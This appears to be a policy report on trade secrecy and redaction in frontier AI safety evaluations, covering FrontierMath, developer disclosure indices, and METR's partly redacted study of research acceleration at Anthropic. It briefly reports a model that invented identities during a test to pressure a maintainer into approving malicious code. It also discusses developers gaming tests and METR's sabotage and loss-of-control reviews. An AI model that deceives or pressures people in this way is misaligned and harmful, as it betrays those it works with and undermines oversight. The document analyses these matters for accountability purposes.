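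Competitors and foreign governments can read public documents too. A Chinese developer could copy an American company's testing or training methods as easily as a domestic rival could, and the American company would have little chance of recovering its losses in court. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* says the EU's disclosure duties could erode the confidentiality that gives trade secrets their value.

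Only some of these arguments support a trade secret exemption. Public safety, cybersecurity and national security are separate grounds for redaction in SB 53, and Hattingh's limit would not affect them. The trade secret exemption is needed only for information whose release would harm the company without endangering anyone. The best argument for exempting such information is that a company has less reason to develop a better safety test if it must give the method to rivals. But when rivals adopt a better test, their models may become safer, so the public loses less from such copying than from the copying of an ordinary product.

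Companies might also write less honestly if they had to publish everything. All three states can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which already gives it a reason to promise little. If it had to publish every doubt its staff recorded about a model, managers might discourage them from recording doubts. The same concern partly explains the EU's approach. The European Commission's *Recital 167* connects confidentiality with "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, and a developer likewise has more reason to be frank with officials who cannot publish what it tells them.

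This argument supports withholding some information from the public, but the American laws also let developers withhold it from the state. Giving officials the full text carries some risk, since a foreign intelligence service could steal any additional copy. Illinois already addresses this risk for auditors by letting developers require them to read documents on the premises. Officials could inspect redacted passages the same way, without holding a copy.

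Even with confidential access, officials might not question a company's trade secrecy claims. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists such claims among the challenges of enforcing the AI Act. If the developer has signed the Code, the AI Office can compare a claim with the full text, but outsiders have to trust that it does.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators cannot know in advance which technical details the public will need, so Hattingh wants a general public-interest principle that officials can apply to each new case. He argues that any fixed list of required details would soon be out of date. One could cite the same uncertainty to defend broad redaction rights, but his approach seems better suited to a fast-changing technology, provided that someone other than the developer can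 apply the principle.

### Measuring what companies remove

Of the three state rules, only California's was in force in 2026, so the first evidence of how developers use these rules has to come from documents published there. Anyone can count the redactions in a framework or transparency report if the developer has marked them as SB 53 requires, but none of the three states requires an agency to collect the totals. California's annual reports, which begin in January 2027, will cover safety incidents and employees' reports, and the annual reports in New York and Illinois will also focus on incidents.

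Counting redactions would be less informative than checking whether a reader can tell what the developer tested, what result would have worried it and what it found. A low count would be hard to interpret, because a vague framework needs no redactions. A framework with ten redactions might still answer all three questions.

The reasons developers give for redactions would be useful evidence about their motives. If developers cited only trade secrets for most redactions, commercial interests would be the most likely explanation, and Hattingh's limit could make a large difference. The limit would change little if they cited public safety for most of them. However, developers can cite several grounds for the same redaction, and they have an incentive to add public safety to a commercial claim because it sounds better.

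Commercial secrets usually lapse sooner than dangers do, so later versions of a framework could help separate the two. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, and SB 53 allows only necessary redactions in each new version they publish. They should therefore restore any passage that is no longer a trade secret, unless they can give another reason for redacting it.

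## Why are evaluations kept secret?

Evaluators keep test questions secret mainly because a score means little if the model has already seen the answers. This justifies hiding the questions, but not how the evaluator ran the test or what it found. Developers often withhold those details too, including many that would do little to help a competitor.

A developer can withhold any of an evaluation's test items (the questions and their answers), its method of running and scoring the test, the results, and the fact that it ran the test at all. It might do so to keep the answers out of training data, to prevent gaming, to stop dangerous information from spreading, or to stay ahead of competitors.

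### Keeping answers out of training data

Suppose a model would get half the questions right on a 200-question test. Someone posts 40 of the questions online with their answers, and the developer collects that page as training data. The model now answers all 40 correctly instead of about 20. It still gets half of the other 160 right, so it scores 120 out of 200, or 60%, even though it is no more capable than before.

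An evaluator who knows which questions leaked can drop them and score the model on the remaining 160, which gives the true figure of 50%. If nobody knows, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is when the test measures dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is when the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

None of this is a reason to hide the method or the results. A model does not get better at virology by learning in training that a test had 200 multiple-choice questions and that an earlier model got half of them right. Publishing a sample question would also have little effect on the score. A model that already had an even chance of answering it correctly would gain half a question on average, or 0.25 percentage points. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) also recommends publishing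 one example from a private test, because this is much less risky than publishing the whole test.

Worry about contamination is also a reason to disclose more about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

### Gaming, danger and commercial value

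A developer that has a test's questions can game the test without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score. Suppose it tries 20 versions that would each average 50% on the 200-question test. If their errors were independent, the best one would typically score about 57% by chance alone. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have sometimes tested several variants to do well on particular capability benchmarks, and that the same could happen with safety tests.

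A developer that has the questions can game a test even if the public never sees them, so the evaluator has to hide them from the developer. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason for an outside evaluator to hold the test, but it does little to justify a developer keeping outsiders from seeing a test it wrote itself. Some details of the method can also help a developer game a test. For instance, if it knows that an automated grader tends to favour long answers, it can train its model to write them.

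Evaluators are justified in hiding test items that would be dangerous to publish, such as the answer key to a test on biological weapons. They can also be justified in hiding part of their method. Reed and colleagues suggest that attackers might benefit from a full description of elicitation, the use of special prompts and tools to get the best performance out of a model. But evaluators can often remove only the dangerous part and publish the rest. In 2024, for example, OpenAI published sample questions from a study of biological threats with the most sensitive elements redacted.

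Tests have commercial value partly because developers can also use them to build models. A developer with a difficult, well-written test can run it on each experimental model to see which changes help. Elicitation techniques can also be valuable, since they may improve the finished product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that detailed reports by outside assessors can expose proprietary information, which may make developers less willing to give them access.

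Hiding the fact that a test took place is the hardest kind of secrecy to justify. Before a release, disclosing the test might reveal that an unannounced model exists. After the release, secrecy mainly lets a developer run five tests and publish only the three that went well, without readers knowing about the other two.

| | Keeping answers out of training data | Preventing gaming | Danger | Commercial advantage |
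|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Strong | Strong if the developer does not have them | Strong for subjects such as weapons | Strong for tests that are costly to write |
| Method | None | Weak, except for details of grading | Some, for elicitation | Some, for new techniques |
| Results | None | Weak for a total score, stronger for scores on each question | Weak for a total score, stronger for detailed failures | Some before release, little afterwards |
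| Fact that a test was run | None | Some before the test, none afterwards | Weak | Some before release, little afterwards |

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original mathematics problems that would each typically take a specialist several hours. More than 60 mathematicians contributed and signed NDAs to keep the problems confidential. Epoch also told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in common online editors. According to news coverage, the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

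OpenAI already had most of the FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions except for a set that Epoch was holding back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved only 2%. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its "support", but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

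Many of the mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only after that. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians had not known who might use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, without naming it. In its later statement, Epoch acknowledged that the contract would have allowed it to tell all of them this. The contract therefore explains why nobody heard OpenAI's name, but Epoch was responsible for many contributors not knowing that any AI company was involved.

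OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reports. Several people on LessWrong replied that even a written promise would not be enough, because OpenAI could still use the problems to compare experimental models. Epoch's lead mathematician believed that o3's score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

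Epoch was preparing 50 problems for that purpose. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. A set this small gives only a rough check. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50. This would be enough to distinguish it from a model that can solve 2%, but not to detect a score inflated by a few points.

Epoch had a good reason to keep the problems secret, but that reason did not justify hiding who had them. Readers who trusted the test because no AI company could train on it needed to know that OpenAI was an exception. The agreement also gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, since Epoch could test any company's model but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

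Epoch AI promised to publish information about industry funding and access, and to give it to future contributors before they take part. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the test. For a later collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems* offers paid access to the programs that check solutions, and commits to offering it uniformly, with no exclusive access.

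Secrecy may also have made mistakes harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so most mathematicians still cannot check the rest.

### How much developers disclose

Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a chance to respond. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that drop exaggerates any real decline, because only nine questions stayed the same and some of the others became stricter. The answers about evaluations are more informative than the overall score.

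| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and reported at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| What outsiders need to repeat a risk test | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |

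Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, and publish less about risks because doing so could lead to lawsuits. The figures fit that explanation better than they fit trade secrecy, since a test of a model's coding ability can be as valuable to a competitor as a test of its knowledge of weapons. The differences between companies also seem too large for the law to be the main cause. American trade secret law protects both IBM, which scored 95, and xAI, which scored 14. IBM may have less to lose from openness because it sells mainly to businesses and does not compete to have the most capable model.

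These scores are from before January 2026, when California began to require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to June 3. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades depend on how well each company tests its models as well as on what it publishes, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company is withholding information.

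Reed and colleagues checked the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 23 criteria for good reporting. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other 7. All three lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. On any one test, Gemini's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, while Claude's met up to 11 of 23.

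Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report might have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

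Google's report compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. They took the experts' scores from published research, so neither trade secrecy nor safety can explain why Google left them out.

The largest and newest count, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It checked whether about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models came with the basic settings needed to run the test again. For most tests, it looked for only the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the results. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a model's performance on the same test, the developers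 gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 17% on average.

A temperature setting has little value as a secret, and outsiders with no model to protect usually omitted it too. Much of the missing information is therefore probably due to habit, or to how Reuel and colleagues collected the data, rather than to deliberate secrecy. Developers that release their models' weights can be just as vague. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that these developers' documents often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone tested it.

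### Proposed reporting standards

Reed and colleagues took their criteria from STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Developers earn credit for explaining what danger a test is meant to detect, what score would rule that danger in or out, how they wrote and graded the questions, which version of the model they tested and with what safeguards, and how human experts performed. They also earn credit for providing a sample question and reporting any notable disagreements about what the results mean. Each criterion has a minimum standard for partial credit and a higher one for full credit.

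STREAM lets developers leave dangerous details out of a published report if they show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Reed and colleagues recommend the same for commercially valuable details of elicitation. Someone outside the company can then check what trade secrecy keeps from the public, though the public still has to trust whoever does the checking.

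The first version of STREAM covers only question-and-answer tests about chemical and biological risks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other risks, such as cyberattacks. STREAM also measures the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad evaluation.

Reuel and colleagues want to make reporting less work. Developers have rarely adopted standards that involve filling in new forms, so Evaluation Cards automatically assembles a record from what developers and others have already published, and shows readers what is missing. It has 28 fields for documenting a test, and the typical test had information for only about 11% of them. It gives no grades and cannot recover unpublished information. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, has published similar advice, including that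 evaluators describe each test separately and explain how they elicited the model's abilities.

### Is trade secrecy the reason developers give?

There is little evidence that developers rely on trade secrecy to justify withholding evaluations. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cite security as the reason for withholding some information. They also quote three companies that declined to take part in the index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other companies, and the third said it was too busy. Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its evaluations except for "sensitive details", which could cover both dangerous and commercial information.

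Developers may still have unstated commercial motives. OpenAI has admitted to competitive reasons for hiding its models' reasoning, and it may have similar reasons for keeping its best tests secret. Reed and colleagues could only suggest why all three reports omitted the same details, listing security, contamination and commercial value as possibilities. The justifications that California requires for redactions may eventually provide better evidence.

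The prominent AI lawsuits concern system prompts, source code and training data, so they do not settle whether an evaluation suite can be a trade secret. A private test like FrontierMath should have a good chance of qualifying under the ordinary definition. Its contributors signed NDAs, a competitor could use it to improve its own models, and one person on LessWrong estimated that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million to create. The name of the company that paid for it, or a bare score, would be harder to claim as a trade secret.

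Testing a competitor's model with secret questions can put their trade secret protection at risk, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the competitor's computers. A court might treat this like the disclosure to ChatGPT that defeated the claims in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, unless the competitor had agreed to keep the questions confidential. An evaluator that wants its questions to stay secret and legally protected should therefore get that agreement before running the test.

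## What do outside evaluators see, and who decides what they may publish?

Outside evaluators sometimes see unreleased models and internal data that a developer would never publish. In exchange, the developer usually decides how much of that evidence the evaluators can include in their reports. Some developers have begun to give up control over what evaluators conclude, but the reports may still omit most of the evidence for those conclusions.

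### What each level of access allows

An evaluator with no special access uses a released model as any customer would. If the evaluator asked the 300 biology questions this way and the model refused most of them, the evaluator would learn something about the model's safeguards, but not whether the model knows the answers. To find that out, it may need a version without safeguards, which the developer has to provide. Access before release lets the evaluator raise a problem while the developer can still fix it. Outside evaluators also need special access from the developer to test models it uses internally and never releases.

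Evaluators can learn things from documents and staff that they cannot learn by testing a model, such as how employees use it and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. An evaluator who works in the company's offices might also find things they would not have known to ask for, such as a test that staff ran but left out of the published report.

Much of what is publicly known about these arrangements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, which developers often hide from users. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally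 and how fast they were progressing.

An evaluator can have deep access of one kind and none of another. Later in 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR relied on internal data and conversations with staff. It did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

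### Who controls the report

METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Its study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out just over two weeks later under terms that gave METR more freedom.

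| | Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Study of research speed, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic's internal data, plus interviews with staff |
| Could a company stop publication? | No, but it could leave before approving the use of its information | Yes | METR kept control of its conclusions |
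| What could a company redact? | Its own non-public information | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| Did METR report redactions? | Only those it thought highly relevant to its conclusions | Reported that there were none | Yes, and whether its findings depended on them |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments changed none of their conclusions. But an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know while writing that the company could block it.

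The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve its publication, but each could leave the project without public notice until it had approved the release of some of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left, readers would have seen results for the other four without learning about the fifth, and the industry would have looked safer than it was. METR acknowledges that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

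The right to report redactions is valuable because without it, readers cannot tell whether an evaluator found little evidence or found plenty but could not publish it. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify the redactions in their own safety documents, which gives readers similar information. In the Frontier Risk Report, however, METR had to judge which redactions were worth mentioning. The report says that companies removed some interesting supporting details and that the text does not note these removals.

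An evaluator with the full text can also check a developer's reasons for redacting its own documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. In a later review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It still considered the labels broadly appropriate, and thought that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

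California and New York do not require this kind of check, and it covers only passages the developer has marked as redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal evaluation suites and a staff survey. In its updated review, METR (2026) says it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

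A developer can also limit what an evaluator investigates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check during the study of research speed. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

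### Government testers

Government testers also depend largely on voluntary access. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not include the agreements' text, so readers could not tell from it what the companies were entitled to keep private.

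The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. Some of what happens in the institute's tests becomes public. For example, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5 model had invented identities during one test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

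Governments also support private evaluators. METR lists UK AISI among its funders and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is the clearest example of an evaluator seeing much more than it may be able to publish. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

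METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa notes that not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

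Suppose the score had previously risen by 10 points a year. METR's main analysis would imply that it then rose by 19 points a year, while the alternative analyses would give anywhere from 11, which is hardly any acceleration, to 29. When METR included models from all developers, the rate increased by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

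METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. According to the public report, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments that didn't seem worth a day or two of programming, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though faster coding doesn't by itself shorten the time a model takes to train. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence.

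Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in the methods for building models, as opposed to the use of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would help a reader judge where the acceleration came from, and the details of the bottlenecks would help show whether it was likely to continue.

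A competitor could use the same information to decide what to work on. If Anthropic had found that one kind of research was producing results and another had stalled, the competitor could skip some expensive experiments. Knowledge of what to avoid can be a trade secret, so at least some of the redacted material probably qualifies. But Anthropic did not redact everything of that kind. It let METR include unreleased models in the published trend, so competitors could see roughly how far those models were ahead of its public ones.

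The redactions matter mainly because the benchmark trend cannot settle the question. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the hidden evidence rules out a figure like 1.1 or merely fits better with a figure near 2. Other experts might interpret the evidence differently from METR, but they cannot see it.

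### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access also allowed a comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

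The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

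Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its central estimate, but it did not tell the public that it considered the opposite plausible. That uncertainty seems unlikely to have been a valuable trade secret. Competitors already knew that the estimate was below 2, and learning that it might be slightly above 2 would not have helped them build anything. Anthropic could have disclosed the uncertainty in one sentence and kept all the underlying measurements secret.

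The omission also delayed public debate. METR's review came out in November, the same week that Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Someone who read only the public report in August would have had less warning than someone who read the private one.

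### The House of Commons asks for the full text

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writing that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

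Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case against publication but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

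Anthropic could have agreed without losing trade secret protection, since a secret shown in confidence stays protected. It had already shown the same information to METR. White's letter mentions no legal obstacle, so the refusal looks like a choice about risk and commercial value.

Anthropic owns the information and has the right to redact it from METR's report. If the committee had asked METR for the full text instead of Anthropic, METR would presumably have needed Anthropic's permission. Handing it over without permission could have been both a breach of contract and misappropriation. The law therefore limits the committee's access by leaving the decision to Anthropic.

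Anthropic could have cited parliamentary privilege as a better reason for refusing. It prevents anyone from suing a member of Parliament for revealing a secret in a debate. In 2018, Peter Hain used this privilege to tell the House of Lords that Philip Green was the businessman behind an injunction that barred a newspaper from publishing allegations about him. If a committee member revealed Anthropic's secrets in the same way, the company could not recover its losses from that member, which gives it more reason to refuse confidential access, as in the earlier worked example. Letting members read the redacted passages without keeping a copy would reduce the risk, because they could not repeat many detailed measurements from memory.

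The reason White did give could be commercial or about safety. Anthropic loses part of its lead if other developers learn how to go faster. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for companies to slow down, so Anthropic may sincerely believe that speeding up its rivals would be dangerous. Either reason justifies withholding the information from other developers, but justifies withholding it from a committee only if the committee might leak it. Byrne has now dropped publication from the request, so Anthropic's response to the second letter should be more informative than its first refusal.

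A company that works with one part of the British state does not necessarily give another part the same access. In the letter, White praises Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI, which is part of the government that Byrne's committee scrutinises. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have liked fewer redactions in METR's report, but accepts them if the report would not have been available otherwise. With a subpoena, legislators would not have to accept redactions in exchange for access, but they would have to decide for themselves what to keep confidential.

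### Could an evaluator leak the secrets?

Sharing a secret with outsiders increases the risk that it will leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

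These incidents give developers some reason to be careful. METR works with several competing companies, so a thief who got deep into its systems might learn the secrets of more than one. The exposed connection was also a mistake that any organisation could make. But we can't judge how likely a serious leak is from two incidents in one year, neither of which seems to have exposed a developer's secrets. METR's account is also the only evidence about them.

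METR tries to limit what a thief or careless employee could reveal. In an earlier post, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to each other. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to put sensitive information in the titles of calendar events, or to bet on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

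Some of these rules also limit what METR's staff can say publicly. Staff should not base comments about a developer on non-public information, and they are asked to avoid sweeping statements outside official publications, such as that no company is close to a particular capability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something could let people work out by elimination what it does have. So a confidentiality agreement that covers one company's data can make an expert more cautious in speaking about the whole industry.

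Developers can reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the evidence on their own computers and letting evaluators work there. Anthropic's new arrangement with METR moves in that direction. Embedding evaluators with access comparable to an employee's adds a few people to the many who already know the company's secrets. At a company with a large staff that rivals are trying to hire, six more people probably add little to the danger. The risk of a leak through an evaluator therefore seems a weak reason to refuse access altogether, though it is a better reason to limit the number of copies of the evidence.

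### How much evidence should evaluators publish?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI well enough for an evaluator to simply certify that a company is safe. In her view, readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

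Cotra thinks published evidence would have three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which is hard now because of legal and social barriers to sharing details privately with competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress than employees do, could contribute. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly one.

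In its October announcement, Anthropic says it wants evaluators to publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". But it argues that some information would help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

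Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary to protect intellectual property, so the disagreement is about how much to redact. The answer depends partly on the type of information. If a developer publishes a better way to monitor its models and competitors copy it, the public is safer. Cotra lists this benefit first, and for this kind of evidence it outweighs most commercial objections. If competitors copy a method for making research faster, the public may be less safe, at least if Amodei is right about the danger of going too fast. Anthropic's case for redaction is therefore stronger for METR's study of research speed than it would be for a study of monitoring or safeguards.

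Some evidence about research speed seems more dangerous to publish than the rest. A competitor would learn less from an estimate of how much better methods contributed to progress than from a description of those methods. METR's table shows that Anthropic withheld estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders cannot judge whether a rounded figure or a wide range would have been safe to publish. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. It did not say whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons, but said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

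### Are evaluators independent enough to rely on?

An evaluator's independence matters more when it can publish less of its evidence. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while people still questioned the science and the evaluators' independence.

METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes mainly from donations by other people and foundations, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. In the study of research speed, it used this access mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict of interest checked the person's work.

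A larger worry is that METR needs companies to keep giving it access. As a reader commented below the summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR acknowledges that its relationships with companies affected the report. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. During the study of research speed, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

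Still, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic while depending on it for access. METR (2026) concluded in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report. It published both its original review and a version revised in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original.

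This suggests that METR will contradict a company on an important point when it can show its reasons. It is less reassuring about smaller criticisms, which METR admits it sometimes drops. It is also less reassuring about redacted evidence, because outsiders cannot check whether METR was too generous.

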